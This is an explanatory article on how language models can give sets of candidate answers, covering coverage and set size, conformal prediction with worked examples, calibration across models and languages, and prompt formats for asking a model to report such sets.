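# Asking a language model for a set of possible answers, and how reliable such sets are

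## What a prediction set is and how a model can report one

Most people who ask a language model a question take a single answer, but they can also ask for a short list of every answer that might be correct. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) motivates such lists with a kitchen robot that relies on a language model to plan its next step. Someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", but there are two bowls on the counter, a plastic one and a metal one that could damage the microwave or even start a fire. The person means the plastic bowl but has not said so. The robot may microwave the metal bowl if it acts on the model's first choice, but if it checks every instruction with its owner, it saves the owner little work.

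Suppose the model has drafted some possible next steps: A, put the plastic bowl in the microwave; B, put the sponge in the microwave; C, put the metal bowl in the microwave; D, put the plastic bowl in the drawer; E, an option not listed here. Another prompt asks which options could be correct, and the model writes a line such as "Prediction set: [A, C]". The robot would act immediately if the set had one option, but this set has two, so it has to ask which bowl to use. Ren and colleagues tried this form of reply on a different task, in which a robot arm moves coloured blocks and bowls around a table, but the same format can be used for the microwave example.

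The list in square brackets is a prediction set, a group of candidate answers given in place of a single answer and meant to contain the correct one. It is also a reported set, because the model wrote it out itself. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) study a statistical method for building prediction sets from a model's scores. They compare a prediction set to a doctor's differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could plausibly explain a patient's symptoms.

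### Coverage and size

A prediction set is useful only if the right answer is usually somewhere in it. Coverage is the share of questions on which the set contains the correct answer. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes*, write it as a probability. If X is a question drawn at random, Y its correct answer and C(X) the set, then

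coverage = P(Y ∈ C(X)).

The user chooses a target level, such as 90%, and wants coverage to be at least that high. The target is usually written 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the user accepts, here 0.1. Coverage is an average, so it can hide poor results on some kinds of question. If a fifth of the questions are hard, a system that covers all the easy ones and only half of the hard ones still reaches 90%.

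If the robot's set is [A], it microwaves the plastic bowl, which is correct. If the set is [A, C], it asks and the person picks A. If the set is [B, C], it also asks, but the person sees no correct option and stops the robot. The dangerous set is [C], because the robot microwaves the metal bowl without asking. As long as the person answers faithfully and the robot can carry out the step, the job fails only when the set lacks the right option. This lets Ren and colleagues turn a guarantee about coverage into a guarantee about completed tasks.

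High coverage alone doesn't make a prediction set useful, though. The set [A, B, C, D, E] always contains the correct option, because E covers anything the other four leave out, but the robot learns nothing from it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a procedure that meets a coverage target exactly while ignoring the question: it returns every possible answer with probability 1 − ε and the empty set otherwise. At a target of 90%, this procedure has 90% coverage on any question.

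A coverage figure should be reported with the set size, which is the number of options in the set. When only one answer is correct, a smaller set is better at equal coverage. Larger sets also make more work for the person, who has to rule out each extra option, and any set of two or more makes the robot interrupt them. If the set has only one option, called a singleton, the robot acts on it without asking. A wrong singleton is therefore worse than a larger set that also misses the correct answer, because with the larger set a person sees the options before the robot acts.

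### From token probabilities to a set

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

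This gives a probability for the next token, but the robot needs one for each plan. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence gives a number for the whole sentence, but every factor is at most one, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones regardless of meaning. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the plans in the prompt as options A, B, C and so on, and asking for the correct letter. Each option then corresponds to a single token, and the probability of "A" as the next token is the score of option A. Kumar and colleagues do the same with four-option exam questions. They take the logits of the four letters, apply softmax to those alone, and average the results over ten versions of the prompt.

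Suppose the logits in the microwave example are 3 for A, 2 for C, 0 for D and for E, and −1 for B. Raising *e* to each logit gives about 20.1, 7.4, 1, 1 and 0.4, which add up to about 29.9. Dividing each by that total gives A a probability of 0.67, C 0.25, and each of the others less than 0.04.

Someone outside the model can turn these scores into a thresholded set by fixing a cut-off and keeping every option that reaches it. A cut-off of 0.15 keeps A and C, one of 0.30 keeps only A, and one of 0.02 also keeps D and E. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage but makes the set larger. Conformal prediction, the method that Kumar and colleagues study, chooses the cut-off using questions with known answers.

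The other way to get a set is to ask the model for one and read its reply. The model generates this reply from next-token probabilities, as it does all its text, but no step compares each option's score with a cut-off. A written list such as "[A, C]" need not agree with the probabilities that the same model would give to the letters. Ren and colleagues also point out that ε plays no part in a plain request, so the user cannot set the success rate.

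One reason to use a written list anyway is that it is available even when the model's token probabilities are not. Many companies offer their models only through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and sends back text, and *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) notes that many such models do not return the logarithms of the token probabilities. For example, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer through which software written for OpenAI's interface can call Anthropic's Claude models. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities, and the matching field in the response is always empty. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for auditing language models, lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return per-token probabilities. But *Pinocchio* names GPT, OpenAI's own family, among the models that do not, so it seems wise to check the particular model before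 planning to use its scores.

### One unknown answer, or several valid ones

So far each question has had one correct answer. Many questions have more, and a set then means something different.

Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, distinguish sets that describe incomplete knowledge from sets that describe a thing in the world, though the two kinds look alike when written down. Someone with only a rough idea of a president's date of birth can give a range of dates. Exactly one date in the range is right, and the others are included only because the speaker does not know which one it is, so the range shrinks as the speaker learns more. In contrast, all the members of the set of a person's sisters belong to it, and learning more about the family gives no reason to remove any of them.

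The same distinction applies to questions put to a language model. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of questions designed to separate the cases. A well-specified question with one correct response tests knowledge, and any uncertainty about it comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A request for an example of a desert animal has many correct responses, so a model can spread its probability over a dozen animals without being ignorant about any of them.

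What counts as a good set depends on how many answers are correct. If only one is correct, a set of three options contains at least two wrong ones, and shortening it is an improvement as long as the correct one stays in. If several are correct, a shorter set may leave some of them out. How much that matters depends on the task. Goloburda and colleagues took a question that asked for the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War and reworded it to ask for one of the two. A single name fully answers the reworded question but only half of the original. Naming fewer options than are correct is called under-selection, and a score that checks only whether at least one correct option is present cannot detect it.

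When either a Coke or a Sprite will do, Ren and colleagues use the lenient standard, which requires the set to contain at least one acceptable option. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, find this too weak for a robot that asks questions. In their example, a robot is told to bring the soda, and its set is Coke, Sprite and Apple. The set counts as a success because it contains the intended drink, but the robot will ask the wrong question because an apple isn't a soda. They therefore also report an exact-set rate, the share of questions on which the set equals the full list of valid options. This requires a closed list of options that somebody has labelled in full, so it would make little sense for a question about desert animals.

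An ambiguous instruction can be treated as having one correct answer or several. The person at the microwave has one bowl in mind, so for this job one answer is correct, and the robot doesn't know which bowl the person means. But someone who judges only the words could call both bowls valid readings. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) take this second view of the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" They count both Sterling Holloway, from the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson, from the 2016 film, as correct.

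Tang and colleagues add that a model may have learned about only one of the two films. Its set can then include every answer it has learned and still omit a valid answer to the question. They want to estimate the answers that the particular model has learned, since these bear on whether it should answer, ask for clarification or decline. For a user who needs every valid answer, the set is incomplete if any are missing, whether or not the model has learned them.

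### A set compared with an answer and a percentage

The more familiar way to have a model express uncertainty in words is to ask for one answer and a confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an explicit number, such as "70%", from hedging phrases that imply one. With a number, the user can accept every answer above 95% and look up the rest, or sort a thousand answers and check those with the lowest confidence first. When the harm from a mistake is known, the user can also multiply it by the chance of the mistake.

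A set lets the user act in ways that a single answer with a confidence score does not. A robot given "the plastic bowl, 70%" has reason to hesitate but doesn't know what to ask. With "[A, C]", it can ask which of the two bowls the person means. In a food-sorting task, Ren and colleagues turn a set containing "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate" into a question about whether the person likes peanut butter. A doctor with two candidate diagnoses can order the test that separates them, or choose a treatment that is safe under both. If coverage is high, the user can also stop worrying about the options that are not in the set.

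A set does not show how likely each of its members is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe a set as separating the values still considered possible from those definitely excluded, whereas a probability distribution also grades the possible ones. The bare list "[A, C]" looks the same whether the model favours A slightly or overwhelmingly. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) argues that a set still offers everything a single answer does, because a user can always take the candidate with the highest confidence score. That holds for a thresholded set, whose members come with scores, but a reported set has no such ranking unless the prompt asks for one.

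*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes two intermediate forms. One prompt asks for two candidate answers with a probability for each. Another asks for a whole distribution, in which the probabilities must sum to 1 and a "None of the above" entry takes up the remainder on open-ended questions. A model asked for one answer and one number can focus on its existing top answer, so the longer forms have it divide 100% among several answers, which makes it at least list the alternatives.

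A single percentage also does not show which of the cases distinguished above applies. An answer at 50% may come from a model that does not know a date, from a question with two good answers, or from a question that leaves out which film it means. Goloburda and colleagues stress that these cases call for different responses: look up the fact or abstain when the model does not know it, give one answer when several are good, and ask the user when the question is unclear. A reader can often infer the cause from the answers in a set, even though it is not labeled. For example, two candidate years for one event suggest a gap in knowledge, while a set containing both Holloway and Johansson suggests that the question could refer to either film.

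All these uses depend on what the set contains, and with a reported set the user has only the model's list to rely on. Does a set that the model writes down contain the right answer as often as the user needs, without being padded with wrong answers?

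## How sets are built from a model's probabilities

Suppose a model answering a four-option exam question gives A a probability of 0.55, B 0.25, C 0.12 and D 0.08. A user who wants the set to contain the correct answer 90% of the time has to decide how many options to keep.

### Adding up probabilities

The obvious rule, cumulative thresholding, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the target. With probabilities of 0.55 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.12 for C, the total is 0.80 after B and 0.92 after C, so a 90% target gives the set {A, B, C}. This rule needs no calibration examples.

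The rule works if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that among questions where the model gives these four probabilities, A is correct 55% of the time, B 25%, and so on. The set {A, B, C} then contains the answer to 92% of those questions. The rule also reaches at least 90% on questions with other probabilities, so overall coverage is at least 90%. But if D is correct 20% of the time, the same set covers only 80%, and the user can't tell this from the probabilities alone.

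Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 2,816 English medical exam questions. The model gave one option a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the questions, but that option was correct only 65.6% of the time. Cumulative thresholding at 90% would return only that option for each of these questions. These sets would miss the correct answer on about 24% of all the exam questions, so coverage could not exceed about 76% even if every other set contained the answer.

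A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the probabilities in the example become roughly A 0.40, B 0.27, C 0.19 and D 0.15, and the cumulative rule now keeps all four options. Mariya chose T using questions with known answers and needed a value of 8.7 for Qwen in English, which cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 39 percentage points to 7. Kumar and colleagues found gaps of only 1 to 7 points, depending on the subject, in the unadjusted probabilities of LLaMA-13B, an older open model. A small average gap does not guarantee coverage, whether or not the probabilities have been scaled.

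### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction doesn't require accurate probabilities. It uses calibration examples to find out how low the cut-off has to be for the correct answers to pass. The version that Ren and colleagues use for their robots has four steps:

1. Collect N calibration examples of the same kind as the questions to come.
2. Give each example a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. A high score means that the model gave the truth little probability.
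3. Sort the scores and let q̂ be the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

If N = 19 and ε = 0.1, then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the cut-off is a probability of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The model gave the true answer at least this probability in 18 of the 19 examples. In the running example, only A and B meet the cut-off, so the set is {A, B}.

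The model gives A and B a combined probability of only 80%. The method does not use this total. It sets the cut-off from the calibration examples, in which the model rarely gave the true answer a probability below 0.18. If the model had often been confidently wrong on those examples, q̂ might have been 0.95, and the cut-off of 0.05 would have kept all four options.

The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new question. It also means that the method can exclude options only if it has enough examples. With eight examples and a 90% target, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight scores, so the method has to keep every option. Excluding anything takes at least 9 examples at 90%, and at least 19 at 95%.

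### Why the guarantee holds for a poor model

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) give the short proof in full in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Questions drawn at random from one large pool satisfy this assumption.

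The new question also has a score, 1 minus the probability of its true answer, although nobody can compute it yet. If there are no ties among this score and the 19 calibration scores, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 20. The true answer is in the set exactly when the new score is no greater than q̂, which happens when it ranks among the lowest 18. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90%.

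The guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. It would hold even if the model's probabilities were random noise, but the sets would be nearly useless, because a random selection has to include about 90% of the options to contain the right one 90% of the time. A better model produces smaller sets with the same coverage.

The guarantee also holds up in large tests. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used five language tasks, each with 10,000 six-option multiple-choice questions, and set aside half of the questions in each task for calibration. The target coverage was 90%, and the lowest coverage for any model on any task in the main comparison was 89.56%.

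### When the sets are also the smallest possible

Using one cut-off for all questions works best if the model's probabilities are the true ones. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that, among all rules that reach a given coverage, keeping the options whose true probability exceeds a fixed threshold gives the smallest average set. Each option adds one to the size of a set and raises coverage in proportion to its probability, so taking the most probable options first, whichever question they belong to, reaches the target with the fewest options.

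Suppose half of all questions look like the running example, the other half are so easy that one option has a probability of 1, and all these probabilities are correct. A cut-off of 0.18 gives {A, B} on the harder questions and one option on the easy ones. Coverage is 80% on the harder half and 100% on the easy half, so the average is 90%, with 1.5 options per set. Cumulative thresholding at 90% averages 2 options per set, because each set must reach 90% on its own, which takes three options on the harder questions.

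So the smallest sets are less reliable on harder questions. A method called adaptive prediction sets reduces this problem by calibrating the cumulative rule. Each calibration example's score is the running total of the probabilities from the most likely option down to the true answer, and q̂ replaces the plain rule's 90% cutoff. The options in the running example score 0.55, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, so a q̂ of 0.95 would keep A, B and C. The average guarantee is the same, but Ye and colleagues note that the sets are larger on average.

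A fixed threshold can also produce an empty set. If q̂ were 0.40, the cut-off would be 0.60 and not even A would pass. Sadinle and colleagues show that this tends to happen when the coverage target is low or the answers are easy to tell apart. Their simplest remedy is to return the best guess whenever the set is empty, which cannot lower coverage.

### What an average of 90% can hide

Mariya's study, from November 2026, is a good test of how well the guarantee holds in practice. It compared Qwen with Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a model adapted for Arabic, on the English questions and on 4,927 Arabic ones, most with four options. In each of 100 random splits, the study used a quarter of the questions to fit the temperature, another quarter to set the conformal cut-off and half to test that cut-off. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language,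 target level and raw or scaled probabilities.

But the sets were often too large to be useful. The table shows the results for a 90% target with temperature-scaled probabilities. Its last column follows from the others, because a set that includes every option always contains the answer.

| Model and language | Accuracy of the top answer | Coverage | Average share of options kept | Sets with one option | Sets with every option | Coverage of sets that left something out |
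|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 90.5% | 63% | 23% | 25% | about 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 90.1% | 78% | 5% | 40% | about 84% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 90.2% | 86% | 1% | 55% | about 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 90.0% | 89% | 0.2% | 67% | about 70% |

On the Arabic exam, Jais reached its target mostly by keeping every option in the set. When it did exclude an option, the correct answer was missing about 30% of the time. The English and Arabic exams differ in subject and level, so the gap between their rows does not measure the effect of language.

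Qwen's singletons were correct 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic, both below the 90% target. With raw probabilities, the figures were 83.8% and 70.8%. These shortfalls do not violate the guarantee, because the full sets contain the correct answer often enough to bring overall coverage up to the target. Kumar and colleagues, however, found coverage close to 90% for LLaMA-13B's singletons in most subjects. Anyone who plans to act on singletons should measure their accuracy separately.

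Coverage also varies by topic. Qwen's sets covered 81% of the English microbiology questions and 78% of the Arabic surgery questions, although Mariya calls these figures exploratory and the groups are small. If the groups are known in advance, the user can calibrate each one separately and get 90% coverage in each, but this requires enough examples from every group. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) treats a 90% guarantee for each individual question as unattainable without strong modelling assumptions, and aims only to approximate it.

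The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. One draw of 19 examples may produce a cut-off that is too strict, which the user then applies to every later question. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the resulting coverage. For N = 19 and a 90% target, long-run coverage has about a one in twelve chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 examples, roughly the number they recommend, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and aim slightly above the target, so that the cut-off they draw has a 99% probability of meeting it.

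The methods so far are for questions with one correct answer. For questions with several, Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extension called conformal risk control, which chooses the cut-off to limit the average share of correct answers missing from the set. Unlike the basic method, it addresses under-selection, but someone has to label every correct answer in the calibration examples.

### When the questions or the settings change

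Exchangeability fails if the new questions differ from the calibration examples. Kumar and colleagues set a cut-off for 90% coverage on high school computer science questions and applied it to business ethics, where coverage dropped to about 83%. Coverage changed much less between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

A cut-off set for 90% coverage on one kind of question can give too little or too much coverage on another. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports a test of such a cut-off on a new kind of question with 12 options. A fine-tuned model's coverage was 84.1%, while the base model's was 98.6%, but with almost six options in the average set. Recalibrating on just 60 of the new questions brought both models closer to the target, at 87.5% and 92.1% respectively.

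Coverage can fail even when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the model's temperature and quantization, which means storing the model's numbers with less precision to save memory. For eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when the settings differed, and was 50.8% in the worst case.

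The running example shows how this can happen. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, which turns 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08 into about 0.78, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.02. The order stays the same, but B now falls below the old cut-off of 0.18, so the set becomes {A}. Other mismatches did little harm or made the sets too large. If the settings may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under each one and using the largest q̂, which protects coverage but enlarges the sets. People who use a model through a company's interface may not know when such settings change.

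Models that reason in writing before they answer pose another difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that once the reasoning states an answer, as in "therefore the answer should be: C", the probabilities of the final letters are heavily biased. If the model then gives C nearly all the probability, every other option scores close to 1, and the cut-off can barely separate a plausible alternative from an absurd one. Conformal prediction would still reach its target, but many sets would probably contain every option.

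### When the provider hides the probabilities

The score in conformal prediction can be any number computed from a question and a candidate answer, so the method does not need token probabilities. It can also correct sets that the model wrote itself. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) developed an early version for models whose providers return only text, and reported that it mostly outperformed methods based on logits.

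The usual substitute for a probability is a frequency. The user asks the model the same question many times, at a temperature above zero so that the replies can differ, and counts the answers. Twenty replies to the running example might contain A eleven times, B five times, C three times and D once. The frequencies are 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and each option's score is 1 minus its frequency. The user samples the calibration questions in the same way and finds q̂ from their scores. If q̂ is 0.80, the set is again {A, B}. Dou, Lian and Li (2026), in *Conformal Cascade*, show that the guarantee still holds, because the user samples replies to calibration questions and new ones in the same way. They draw 16 replies from a cheap model, accept its answer if the resulting set has one option, and otherwise send the question to a more expensive model.

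In *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, Yang and Liu (2025) compared answer frequencies from 20 replies with probabilities from logits, using six open models and four exams. They measured how well each separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, frequencies averaged 0.673 and logits 0.661, and the averages on the other exams were at least as close. The sets built from the samples kept the average error rate within the chosen limit. A close match is expected, because each reply was a single token sampled at temperature 1, so the frequencies are rough estimates of the same probabilities. Sampling has a clearer advantage with models that reason before answering, since each reply can follow a different line of reasoning to a different answer.

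Sampling can miss the correct answer. An option with a probability of 0.08, like D, has about a 19% chance of not appearing in 20 replies and less than a 2% chance of not appearing in 50. In multiple choice, the user can still list the missing option with a frequency of zero. If the correct answer is missing from the samples for too many calibration questions, q̂ rises to 1 and every option stays in the set. Open-ended questions have no list of options, so a missing answer can't be restored this way. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) criticises sampling methods for assuming that the true answer will be among the samples, which it calls unrealistic.

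According to *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), the lowest error rate a user can meaningfully request for sets made only of sampled answers is roughly the share of calibration questions on which no correct answer appeared. If that share is 12%, a 90% target can't be met without more samples or a better model. More samples won't help much when the model is consistently wrong, because it will mostly repeat the same mistake.

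The other drawback is the number of replies required. Wang and colleagues draw 20 replies for each four-option question and 50 for each MMLU-Pro question, most of which have ten options. At 20 replies each, calibrating on 1,000 examples takes 20,000 replies before the system can be used, and every new question takes 20 more, while asking the model to report a set takes only one reply per question.

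## How to ask a model for a set

The user can control a reported set only through the wording of the request. For the earlier exam question, where the model gives A a probability of 0.55, B 0.25, C 0.12 and D 0.08, the user can ask for a set of answers in at least six ways.

### A bare list

> Which of these options could be correct? Reply with the letters only.

Asking which options could be correct works with any model that returns text, and a program can easily read the reply. But the word "could" is ambiguous. A model that interprets it as "not impossible" should list all four options, while one that interprets it as "a serious contender" might list only A and B. The reply doesn't show the user which meaning the model used. Seemingly equivalent questions, such as "Which options are plausible?" and "Which options can't you rule out?", can also call for different sets.

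The request should also make clear how many answers can be right. If the user writes "Which options are correct?", a model may return a single letter because only one option is correct, even when it is unsure which. "Possible answers" can mean either several valid answers or several candidates for one. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), which trains models to state accurate confidences, uses a prompt that describes the question as having multiple possible answers and includes the instruction "Enumerate all possible answers you know". That wording suits a request for desert animals. For the exam question, it is safer to write that exactly one option is correct and ask for every option that might be the correct one.

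### A list after worked examples

Another way to convey the standard is to show it. The Prompt Set method of Ren and colleagues puts solved cases in front of the new one. A simplified version looks like this:

> On the table: a blue block, a blue bowl, a green block. Instruction: put the blue object to the right of the green block. Options: (A) blue block to the right of the green block; (B) blue bowl to the right of the green block; (C) blue block to the left of the green block. Possibly correct: A, B.
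>
> [The new case, in the same form.] Possibly correct:

In the original prompt, each case has five options, one of which is "an option not listed here". One case has an instruction about a "blue object", which could be the block or the bowl, so two options fit. Another has an instruction about a green round object, and only one option fits. The two cases show the model when to list both options and when to list only one.

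Showing the model solved examples works best when the instruction is ambiguous, because a person can then label the examples by reading them. With an exam question, the uncertainty is in the model, and nobody can tell from the question alone which wrong options the model is likely to consider. An example that ends in "A, C" may therefore teach it to write two letters whether or not it has two candidates. The examples also don't specify how often the set should contain the correct answer.

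### A list at a stated level

> List options so that the correct answer is in your list with 90% probability. Keep the list as short as you can.

This format lets the user name a target. A model with accurate probabilities that followed the instruction exactly would give the same sets as cumulative thresholding: A and B for a target of 80%; A, B and C for 90%; and all four for 95%.

A similar-looking request sets a cut-off for each option instead:

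> List every option that has at least a 10% chance of being correct.

On the exam question, this also gives A, B and C, but the two wordings can give very different sets on other questions. If one option has a probability of 55% and nine others have 5% each, the 10% cut-off keeps one option, while a list that contains the answer with 90% probability needs eight.

It is also unclear whether the stated coverage level has any effect, since the model has no record of how often its earlier lists contained the answer. No published test appears to vary the level and check whether the sets change. One could run a simple test by asking the model the same questions at 80%, 90% and 99% and comparing the sets. If they barely differ, the level has little effect. Even if the sets grow with the level, checking whether coverage matches it requires questions with known answers.

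### A fixed number of guesses

> Give your two best guesses, most likely first.

In this format, the user decides the set size, so the model no longer has to interpret words like "plausible". The format also works for questions that don't list options, and the answers come ranked.

The drawback is that every question gets the same number of guesses. In the earlier mix, where half of the questions look like the running example and half are easy, two guesses per question give the same 90% coverage as a cut-off of 0.18, but the sets average 2 options instead of 1.5 because the second guess on an easy question is always wrong. A robot that always receives two guesses would also have to ask for help every time, since it never gets a set with only one option.

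A fixed number of guesses can also be too small. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, compiled 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Four guesses would miss at least two of the answers to any question that has six, so a user who needs every valid answer should not fix the number in advance.

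### Guesses with a confidence each

> Give your four best guesses and the probability that each is correct.

Researchers have used this format for several years, often as a baseline. In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto (2024) compared their confidence method with it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The format's main advantage is that the user can choose a cut-off after seeing the reply and change it later without asking the model again.

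The prompts differ on whether the probabilities should add up to 100%. *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) asks for four guesses with a number between 0 and 1 for each, but does not specify what the numbers should add up to. *PIE* (2025) first collects the guesses, then asks for their probabilities and tells the model that these "are independent". That is wrong for a question with one correct answer, because if A is correct then B is not. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares ways to score multiple-choice tests, requires the weights on all options to add up to 1.

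Without such a rule, the numbers can add up to far more than 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on four-option exam questions. They presented each option in turn as the answer and measured the model's confidence in it using three methods: asking for a percentage, asking for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and asking whether the answer was correct and reading off the probability the model gave to "true".

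Only one option can be correct, so a model's confidences in the four options should total 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answer appeared as the model's own reply. When the same answer appeared in the user's message, the average total was lower, at about 135% to 243%. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an option when it was presented as their own answer.

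Totals like these make a set unreliable if it is built by adding up confidences until they reach a target. The first row of the table has the accurate probabilities for the running example. The second has invented confidences that total 240%, and the third has those confidences divided by their total.

| Numbers used | A | B | C | D | Set at a 90% target | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
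| Accurate probabilities | 55% | 25% | 12% | 8% | A, B, C | 92% |
| Stated confidences | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | A | 55% |
| Stated confidences, rescaled | 37.5% | 29% | 21% | 12.5% | A, B, C, D | 100% |

The inflated numbers reach 90% with the first option, so the set contains only that option and is wrong almost half the time. Rescaling the numbers to add up to 100% doesn't correct their proportions, and the set then includes every option. If the user instead keeps each option above a cut-off, inflation makes the set too large. With a cut-off of 0.18, the user would keep A and B using the accurate probabilities, but all four options using the stated confidences. In both cases, the user would need calibration examples to find a cut-off that works.

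The experiment put each option in a separate prompt, so the model could not adjust one number to fit the others. Asking for all four numbers in one reply, and telling the model that they must sum to 100%, should avoid the impossible totals. Most of the 31 models in *Check The Scoreboard* seem to have managed this, but there were exceptions. On 1,000 questions from the MMLU exam, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.002 out of 1 for its allocations, although it picked the right answer 75% of the time when asked for a single answer. Giving every option equal weight would have scored far better, so most of its replies probably broke the required format.

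Confidences also shouldn't have to add up to 100% when several answers are valid, since each valid answer should then have a confidence near 100%. Even without that requirement, models seem to divide their confidence among the valid answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for its top answers with a confidence for each. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, its accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, but its average confidence fell from 82% to 57%. A cut-off chosen on questions with one correct answer would therefore discard many good answers to questions with six.

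### Striking out options

> Exactly one option is correct. List the options that you can rule out.

The set is whatever remains after the model rules options out. An option that the model overlooks therefore stays in the set, whereas it would be missing from an ordinary list. For a user who cares most about coverage, wrongly keeping an option is better than wrongly omitting one.

Early models were bad at it, however. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and several LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on 500 questions from each of four collections about science and common sense, with ten worked examples in each prompt. Each question was cut down to the right option and one wrong option. Identifying the wrong option then also identifies the right one, so a consistent model should do both equally well.

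On all four collections, every model was less accurate when it had to pick the wrong option. The smaller ones often did worse than random guessing. For GPT-3.5 and the largest Falcon model, the two requests led to different answers on 9% to 31% of questions, depending on the collection and on whether the model reasoned in writing first. Repeating the request for the right option changed the answer on only 2% to 9%, so random variation explains little of the gap. In many of the failures that Balepur and colleagues read, the model argued that its choice was correct instead of explaining why it was wrong. They suspect that training data contain far more explanations of right answers than of wrong ones.

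Asking for wrong options also worked badly in a later test. In *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ended their prompt with "Incorrect Option:" and removed the options to which the model then gave above-average probability. On MMLU-Pro, this cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-12B from 43% to 27% and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 50% to 34%. Removing one option at a time lowered accuracy further. But when they asked for the correct option and removed those with below-average probability, accuracy rose above the original levels, to 46% and 54%. The models' probabilities could therefore be used to identify weak options, but not by asking for wrong options directly. Both were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to current assistants.

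The strongest recent models do much better. In *Check The Scoreboard*, a model may eliminate any number of options. It earns credit for each wrong option it eliminates, but gets no credit for the question if it eliminates the correct one. On MMLU, GPT-5 scored 0.925 out of 1, close to its ordinary accuracy of 0.938. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.142, which the study attributes to its tendency not to rule options out.

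GPT-5's score is limited evidence that elimination can produce useful sets, because a model that picks one answer and eliminates all the others gets a score equal to its accuracy. The results on SuperGPQA, a harder collection of graduate-level questions, are better evidence. Gemini 3 Flash answered 67.3% of those questions correctly but scored 0.760 for elimination. A model earns nothing on a question if it eliminates the correct answer, so Gemini's sets must have contained the correct answer at least 76% of the time. They therefore included some correct answers that the model missed when it had to choose only one.

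The scoring rule in the prompt also affects which options a model should keep. Under the rule above, striking out B, C and D in the running example earns 3 points with probability 0.55, or 1.65 on average. Striking out only C and D earns 2 points with probability 0.80, or 1.60 on average. The best set is therefore {A}, even though A has a 45% chance of being wrong.

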